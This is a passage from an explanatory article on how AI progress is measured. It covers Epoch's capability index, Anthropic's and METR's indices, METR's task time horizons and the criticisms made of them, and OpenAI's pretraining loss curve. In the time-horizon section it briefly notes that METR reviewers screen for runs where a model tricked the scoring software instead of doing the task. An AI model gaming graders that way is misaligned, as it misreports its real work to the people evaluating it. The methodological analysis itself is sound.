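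ECI also relies on models being tested under similar conditions, which often isn't the case. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath, with a consistent set-up. It takes other scores from outside sources, which often use different scaffolds (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. If one company's results came from adapted set-ups and another's from standard ones, a joint fit would count the resulting difference in scores as a difference in ability.

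Developers can also choose which results to publish and can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. To counter selective reporting, Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which publish unfavorable results too. Training for benchmarks is harder to correct for, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do it more. If so, ECI understates how far those models are behind the best closed ones.

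A perfect score also creates a mathematical problem. It implies infinite ability, because the logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. Analysts therefore "clip" perfect scores, replacing 100% with a slightly lower figure. The choice of figure can matter a great deal, since 99% is 4.6 in log-odds and 99.9% is 6.9, a difference of 23 points on the scale of the three-model example. Many other scores normally dilute the effect, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice still affects the current version of ECI.

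### How the benchmark mix sets the slope

Because abilities improve at different rates, the pace a composite index shows depends on which abilities its tests cover and how much weight each one gets. Suppose coding speeds up from 10 to 20 points a year, while mathematics stays at 10. An index that gives coding three quarters of the weight goes from 10 points a year to 17.5, a speed-up of 75%. An index that gives coding one quarter goes from 10 to 12.5, a speed-up of 25%. Both indices describe the same models correctly, but a regulator could reach different conclusions depending on which one they used.

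These weights in ECI depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes and how much each one helps to separate models; nobody sets them directly. Ho and colleagues point out that, because the fit uses average scores, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight. The fit would count the halves as two benchmarks, even though the questions are the same.

The effective weight of each benchmark in a composite index also changes over time. A benchmark contributes almost nothing to the ranking of leading models if they all score 98% on it, or all score 1%. The slope of the frontier therefore depends mainly on the few benchmarks where the newest models get middling scores. If coding tests saturate before mathematics tests, mathematics will increasingly determine the measured pace, even if the list of benchmarks stays the same.

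Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues nevertheless think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to test and train models on them. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. If so, the collection would overstate how much AI progress as a whole has sped up.

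New results can also change old scores, because Epoch AI fits all the data together. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points. Astra's score was 169 by 11 November 2026, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a new record for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. Three points are worth about two months of progress at the recent pace. Comparing Astra's original score with a later one for Fable 5.2 would give a rise of eight points, although the rise is five points in the current figures.

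Part of Astra's increase may come from a change of method, although the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Epoch AI had just switched to a Bayesian version of the index, which estimates the probability of each possible value of a model's ability instead of a single best value. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It also allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, and the probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99%. The safest way to measure pace is to recalculate the whole trend from one edition of the data rather than add new scores to an old chart.

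### Re-basing at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, publishes another widely quoted index. It averages models' results on a chosen set of tests without estimating each test's difficulty. As the leading models approach the top of the scale, the firm replaces old tests with harder ones. It has done this repeatedly, cutting the same models' scores to between 56% and 88% of their earlier values.

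Nobody would mistake such a drop for a real loss of ability if the old and new scores appeared side by side. Re-basing also changes the slope, which is a more serious problem. In the table of Tests A and B, the best model gains 10 percentage points on Test A between years 4 and 5, but 38 points on Test B. If a firm switched from Test A to Test B in year 4, progress would seem to speed up sharply just as it had begun to stall. No constant factor converts Test A scores to Test B scores, since the year 4 model's score falls from 88% to 12% and the year 5 model's from 98% to 50%.

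When Epoch AI adds a harder benchmark to ECI, the joint fit of model ability and benchmark difficulty assigns it a high difficulty. A low score on it therefore does not count as a fall in ability, and existing ECI scores should move only slightly. This makes ECI better for comparing models released years apart. The Artificial Analysis index is easier to understand because each score is an average of test results, and it works well for comparing current models on the same version of the index. To measure pace with it, an analyst needs models that Artificial Analysis has rescored on the new version and should calculate each slope within a single version.

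### AECI and MCI

Anthropic's AECI follows the same general approach as ECI but uses different data, including internal benchmarks. These may give the index more information about the newest models, for which many public tests are too easy, but they also prevent outsiders from inspecting the benchmark mix. Ho and colleagues published the code behind ECI, so anyone can refit that index without a particular benchmark. Only Anthropic and those it allows to see the data can do this with AECI.

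AECI's trend also covers only Anthropic's models, while ECI's frontier includes every company's. Because AECI includes unreleased models, it can show a gain before the public indices can.

The choice of Anthropic models can also change the result. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of AECI scores with public models only, with the Opus family only, and with the largest model family at each date. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. Such pairs are poor evidence of progress over time, and counting them as separate models gives their dates extra weight in a fitted line.

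METR used AECI in its assessment of Anthropic and estimated that scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR also drew on other evidence for its wider judgement that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times for that figure. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted parts of the assessment to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

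METR's index, MCI, has a narrower purpose than ECI. Kinniment and colleagues introduced it in a report on METR's evaluations of public models, which concentrated on abilities relevant to AI research and development. ECI is meant to cover general ability, so a gain in AI research skills could raise MCI more. METR also uses its own statistical method for MCI. But the report covers public models, so MCI, like ECI, can't measure progress in unreleased ones. Both indices indicate that the pace has not changed to match OpenAI's loss curve, but this is therefore weaker evidence about unreleased models than about public ones.

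### The disagreement over Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be on trend by one index and far ahead of it by another, as Benjamin Todd described in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview appeared two months later. Epoch AI had not published an official ECI score for Mythos Preview, but outside estimates put it at about 161, close to the trend that had held since 2024. On the version of AECI that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.7, however, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, or in three months if measured to a full release.

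Todd could find no clear account of how the two indices differed. His best guess was that AECI contained more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, while ECI scores for the strongest models depended more on mathematics. That would mean Mythos Preview had made a large advance in coding but not in mathematics. Todd thought agentic coding mattered more to whether AI could speed up its own development, so he recommended paying most attention to Anthropic's index.

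But a reader pointed out in a comment under the article that both readings came from the same AECI data. The ECI estimate came from a chart by Ramez Naam, who had converted Anthropic's scores to the ECI scale to place Mythos Preview alongside models from OpenAI and Google. Todd also says in a footnote that the estimate was scaled from Anthropic's data. Nobody had measured the model separately on Epoch AI's mix of benchmarks, so the difference between the two mixes could not explain the disagreement.

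The choice of comparison group can explain the disagreement. Suppose Anthropic had been four months behind the industry's trend and then made six months of progress in two, which would put it back on the trend. Its new model would look like a threefold speed-up compared with earlier Claude models, but ordinary compared with the best models from all companies. Todd noted elsewhere in the article that Anthropic had been behind on ECI and might simply have caught up. Anthropic's trend also steepened in nostalgebraist's company-by-company ECI record, which suggests that much of the disagreement can be explained without the benchmark mix.

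The conversion between the two scales was also wrong because, according to Todd's footnote, Anthropic had set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 instead of the original June version. Ho and colleagues' estimates place the October version about a fifth of the way from the June version to GPT-5. If GPT-5 stays at 150, the mistake stretches the scale by nearly a quarter, and a model that should score 161 gets about 164. Todd had heard that Naam's chart did not fully correct for this, so the true ECI estimate was probably a little below 161 and even closer to the trend. The error does not affect the claim of six months' progress in two, because it stretches old and new gains equally.

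Todd also cited an expected time horizon of about six hours at an 80% success rate, which would again have meant six months of progress in two months. But he derived that figure from the correlation between METR's horizons and Anthropic's index, so it was not independent confirmation.

Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke, in which he included catching up, and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and Anthropic could not keep increasing size at that rate. He doubted that AI assistance was responsible. One outside estimate was that it made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive, which he estimated would speed up overall progress by only about 20%, far short of a threefold change.

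One model cannot show whether progress has moved to a steeper trend or made a one-off jump. By November 2026, METR's chart included later models, and METR argued that a jump alone did not fit them. dprkay still favoured a large jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, compared with METR's 1.9. On ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, five points above the previous record and above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Catching up can bring a company up to the industry's trend but not above it, so a run of Anthropic models above that trend would be much stronger evidence of a speed-up than Mythos Preview was, though Fable 5.2 is the only case so far.

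## Task time horizons

An ECI score means little without other models' scores to compare it with. METR's time horizon expresses ability in a more familiar unit, the hours a skilled person would need for a task. Both measures use a logistic curve, but difficulty in ECI is estimated from AI models' scores, while METR sets each task's difficulty by timing people on it.

### From timed attempts to a horizon

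METR's first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded how long they took on its tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks without timings, METR's researchers estimated the length.

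The AI model then attempts every task several times, with tools but no human help. METR used about eight runs per task at first and now uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring software instead of doing the work. A computer then fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the part inside σ is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from four hours to eight.

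To find the pace of progress, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

### GPT-5's horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons for GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the whole curve, and so the predicted success rate for a task of any length. An 80% chance has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so *β*(ln 137 − ln 25) must equal 1.39. The difference between the logarithms is 1.70, so *β* is about 0.81.

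| Task length for a skilled person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The curve relating success rate to task length is shallow, so tasks have to be 5.5 times shorter to raise GPT-5's success rate from 50% to 80%. Extrapolating with the same formula puts its 95% horizon at under four minutes and its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

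Most models show a similar gap. The original METR paper found that 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the ratio at about a quarter. The ratio would be about a third if every minute of a task carried the same risk of failure. GPT-5 therefore fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant risk would predict.

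One reason is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports a similar pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, it either always succeeded or always failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

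Retrying helps less when a model fails the same tasks every time. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. But if GPT-5 always fails a third of the tasks, more attempts can't raise the share it completes above two thirds.

The 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 in the original data. The 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long, so the 80% horizon is about two and a half doublings behind. If a new model completes a task half the time, later models would complete it 80% of the time after about 17 months if horizons double every seven months, or about nine months if they double every 3.6 months.

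But the ratio is not constant. METR's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 14. This may not mean that the model was unusually unreliable. METR (2026) explained that the curve has only one slope, so better results on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model is no worse at short tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measure of reliability.

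### From seven months to 3.6

METR has revised its estimate of the doubling time as newer models and tasks have come in.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 3.4 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

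The March 2025 paper already contained signs of faster growth. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, well above the long-run trend. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025.

The January 2026 estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

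The fall from 4.3 months to 3.6 is weak evidence that growth sped up during 2026, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within the January estimate's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. In January, METR also estimated a doubling time shorter than 3.6 months for models since 2024, so growth seems to have slowed down if an analyst starts from that figure instead.

The November figure is more useful for testing a forecast from early 2026, when horizons seemed to be doubling about every 3.5 months. The forecast was that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. The reasoning was that developers had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning from a small base and could not keep up that pace once it used a large share of their computing power. METR's figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, though the 2027 part of the forecast is still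 unresolved.

A METR staff member made a more aggressive prediction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessing that horizons on METR's kind of software task would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure them. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is almost two doublings short of that, but METR's new tasks differ from its old ones.

For the same reason, combining readings from the two suites can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours in February 2026, and the best public model reached 27 hours in November. Those two readings alone give a doubling time of ten months, which could be mistaken for the predicted slowdown.

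### How the tasks affect the estimate

METR's move to the larger suite changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Growth between them | 26 times | 61 times |
| Implied doubling time | 6.2 months | 4.9 months |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and random variation between runs, with a small contribution from new testing software. It thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

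SWE-bench Verified gives a larger discrepancy. Using 2024 models, METR estimated in its original paper a doubling time of 143 days on its own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench times assume an engineer who already knows the code, and METR suspects they understate how long the easier tasks would take an outsider. If the times for easy tasks are too short, the range of task lengths looks wider than it is, and progress looks faster.

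Long tasks are the hardest part of the Time Horizon 1.1 suite to get right. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. On this suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR also needs tasks that the model fails. Of 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and never solved the other five, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

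Near this limit, choices in the statistical analysis matter more. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

Extending the suite takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, more than METR used for all the attempts in its original study.

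### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out exceptions: some simple spatial puzzles take people seconds but defeat AI models, while some work that would take people an extremely long time is quick for an AI.

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks by replacing the line with a flexible curve, and found that the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of how hard it is for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although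 both are tenfold increases.

Part of the cause may be the time people spend getting started. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer (Witkin, *Against the METR graph*). The human times measured for such tasks therefore partly reflect this overhead.

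By all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, the flexible curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight line did. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same answer.

Their reanalysis is consistent with the exponential trend. They estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time, and the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of models' ability than of the actual length of the tasks they can complete, at least for models in the flat range.

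The finding matters more for the future of the chart, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line on tasks longer than those in the old suite, which went up to about 30 hours. If the curve has another flat stretch, a small gain in ability could raise horizons sharply. A steep stretch would make progress look slower than it was. METR's November tasks extend into this range, so they need the same check.

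METR also treats each task's human time as exact, although some tasks have few or no successful attempts and the average leaves out people who failed. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis tested this weakness, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could shift 2.3-fold if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

An error of that size, a factor of 2.3, would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that factor equals just over four months of progress, so a planner with the correct growth rate could still be wrong by that much about when models reach a given horizon.

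Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would probably have needed longer than that to finish it, so counting only successes makes the task seem shorter than it is. In this respect, METR's published figures may understate what models can do.

### Criticisms of the timings and the tasks

Witkin argues that METR's timings are too poor to support any conclusion. He estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task, from engineers recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. It also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus.

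He also thinks the engineers lacked relevant experience. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. METR agrees that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in everyday work. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge. In the original paper, AI performance on those problems was consistent with the contractors' times and worse than would be expected from the maintainers' times.

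If expertise saved the same proportion of time on every task, the error would affect only the level of the horizons. Witkin's stronger argument is that expertise might save a larger proportion on long tasks. Suppose a suitable expert would still need an hour for a one-hour task but could finish an eight-hour task in two hours. A model that progressed from the first task to the second would have doubled its horizon once instead of three times, so the doubling time would be three times as long. METR's comparison covered too few problems to rule this out. The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test works in the other direction. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, long tasks would appear shorter than they are, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do.

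Witkin also argues that METR's confidence intervals are too narrow because they ignore uncertainty in the human times, and he expected that uncertainty to be enormous. ErnestScribbler later added it and found that the intervals for individual horizons widened by only 14%. This result answers the complaint about random error from small samples, but widening the intervals cannot correct for a biased choice of people.

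Some models may also have seen the answers in training. Most of METR's longer tasks come from HCAST, in which Witkin could identify 35 families of related tasks. Solutions were public for 11 of these families, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Leaked answers would exaggerate growth if newer models had memorised more of them than older models, but Witkin does not show that they did.

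Naam objects that the tasks themselves are too tidy. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. But METR found similar rates of improvement on both halves, so the objection casts more doubt on the length of the horizons than on their growth. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google raises the harder question of whether that growth carries over to real jobs.

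METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond METR's own tasks and found broadly similar trends in areas including self-driving and computer use, although the data for any one benchmark were noisy. Witkin replied in a comment on Transformer that many of those benchmarks used estimated human times, had similarly unrealistic tasks, and were targets for developers' training. These similar trends are therefore good evidence of exponential growth on benchmarks, but weaker evidence about work in general.

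Another critic thinks METR underestimates progress because people fail long tasks too. In the original study, 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks (51%) succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

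The comparison with people is fair, but the shorter doubling time is hard to interpret. The new horizon is the task length at which the human and AI success curves cross. When the curves have nearly the same slope, a small improvement in the AI moves that point a long way. If the AI became more reliable than people at every task length, the curves would never cross and the horizon would be infinite.

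### Jobs and autonomy

A horizon of 27 hours means that a model should succeed about half the time on a self-contained task that would take a skilled newcomer more than three working days. This is some evidence of autonomy, because the model has to plan the work, use tools and fix its own mistakes without help. But a single mistake rarely causes failure on these tasks, and none of them involves cooperating or competing with other AI agents, so success doesn't show that a model could safely run a project unsupervised.

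Each task also has to be a single piece of work. A model that solves 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems has not completed a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. Experienced employees know their organisation and its past decisions, while METR's tasks assume little background knowledge. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so the figure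 for software does not apply to law or medicine.

A time horizon also does not directly measure how much faster people work when they use AI. An engineer might save time by giving a model part of a task that is too long for it to complete, or save little on a short task because checking the result takes so long. METR says that estimating the speedup would require much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

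## Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Developers measure it when the model has learned only to make these predictions, whereas time horizons and index scores describe finished models. Measuring it doesn't require test tasks or timing how long people take to do them, and it still distinguishes between models long after a benchmark would have saturated. But a fall in loss doesn't directly show what work a model can do, so analysts have to establish that link separately.

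### From probabilities to perplexity

The average loss over a text, and the perplexity derived from it, are:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

perplexity = e^loss

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the held-out text (text kept out of training), and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy. Suppose a line of held-out code reads "return total / n", and the model has seen everything up to "return".

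| Next token | Probability from the model | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| total | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| / | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| n | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The three values add up to 3.22, so the loss is 1.07 and the perplexity is 2.9. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. Most of the loss comes from the variable name. Doubling that token's probability to 0.2 would cut the loss by 0.23, while raising the division sign's probability to 1 would cut it by only 0.07.

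Loss also measures how well a model could compress the text, because a compression program needs fewer bits to store tokens that the model predicts well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to compress a very large dataset, and that later techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. For example, to predict the next line of a program reliably, a model needs some representation of what the program does.

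### Measuring before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, not for predicting text, so it can make a model more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text. Developers avoid mixing the two effects by measuring loss on the base model, the version produced by pretraining. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

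Written reasoning, or chain of thought, does not affect the measurement either. OpenAI states that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Several products can also come from one base model. OpenAI gives a single loss value for GPT-4o and o1, although only o1 reasons at length before it answers.

### Why companies' values are not comparable

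Some text is easier to predict than other text, so a company that tested its models on repetitive code would report a lower loss than one that used novels, even if the models were equally good. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that held-out text mixes many domains, and introduces a benchmark that measures how well models fit 546 of them.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, cause a second problem. In the example above, a tokenizer that joined "total" and "/" into one token would leave two tokens instead of three. If the model gave the whole line the same probability, the total loss would still be 3.22, but the loss per token would rise from 1.07 to 1.61. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

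Training data also affects loss, because a model that has seen more code will predict code better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If frontier models follow the same pattern, much of the progress in pretraining comes from data, the factor that makes loss hardest to interpret.

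### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measured its models on held-out code from its own codebase. The table gives the values from OpenAI's chart, as listed in *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞.

| Date | Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
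| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 |

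Perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which means the models' typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

Cotra and Denain got their sevenfold figure by fitting two joined straight lines to the 13 public values, leaving out the internal model. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year and the second, which starts in February 2026, by about 0.156 a year. Cotra and Denain call the acceleration very striking. According to Techkoll, other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

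The ratio is uncertain mainly because the earlier slope is so shallow. Loss fell by 0.026 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, but by only 0.009 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. It then fell by 0.139 a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is 5 times as fast if the earlier slope starts from GPT-3.5 and 15 times as fast if it starts from GPT-4. The speedup itself is harder to dispute, because loss fell more in those 11 months (0.127) than in the previous 45 (0.098).

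Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports two doubts about the measurements. The first is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer usually produces fewer, longer tokens, which could have raised the loss per token and hidden some progress in 2024. That would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but a change in 2024 cannot by itself have caused a break almost two years later. The second is that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out text. Random error from a small sample would not easily produce five falls in a row, though the sample could be unrepresentative.

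The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the more serious possibility that recent models predict code better because OpenAI trained them with more emphasis on code. In that case, some of the break would come from a change in the training mix, and loss on other kinds of text would have fallen less.

### Explanations for the break

A sharp fall in loss does not show that AI has started to speed up its own development. 日本時事新聞 reports that Pachocki attributed most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only part of it to automation. Every idea that OpenAI's pretraining staff named as important for GPT-6 Astra came from a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some staff developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and some credited Codex with a key insight.

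In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called gw argues that METR should have treated catching up as the default explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human research and used computing power it already had within a few months.

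GPT-4.5 gives this account some support. It reached 0.876 in February 2025, and OpenAI did not beat that value for a year. Counting only record lows gives a fall of 0.038 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a speed-up of 1.7 times rather than seven. This calculation depends heavily on one unusually large model, but it shows how much of the break could be a recovery from a stall. If gw is right, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The internal model's 0.732 shows no sign of flattening yet.

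More data would help separate these explanations. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three METR researchers on the analysis, hoped other companies would publish their values too. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI would have gained mainly by using more computing power. If they lay below it, better data or methods would have contributed.

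Pachocki reports that OpenAI's work on unsolved mathematics problems began to produce groundbreaking results with a model whose loss was about 0.76. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months. At the old rate, it would take almost three years. However, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that nobody predicted in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 isn't based on a tested relationship.

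### Anthropic's curve and the limits of loss

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) says the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's most capable internally deployed system. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The difference fits gw's account, since a company that had not stalled would have less to recover from, but it does not rule out a real speed-up at both companies.

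Kaplan used both companies' models to show that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Faisal gives these figures for OpenAI, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of ECI.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
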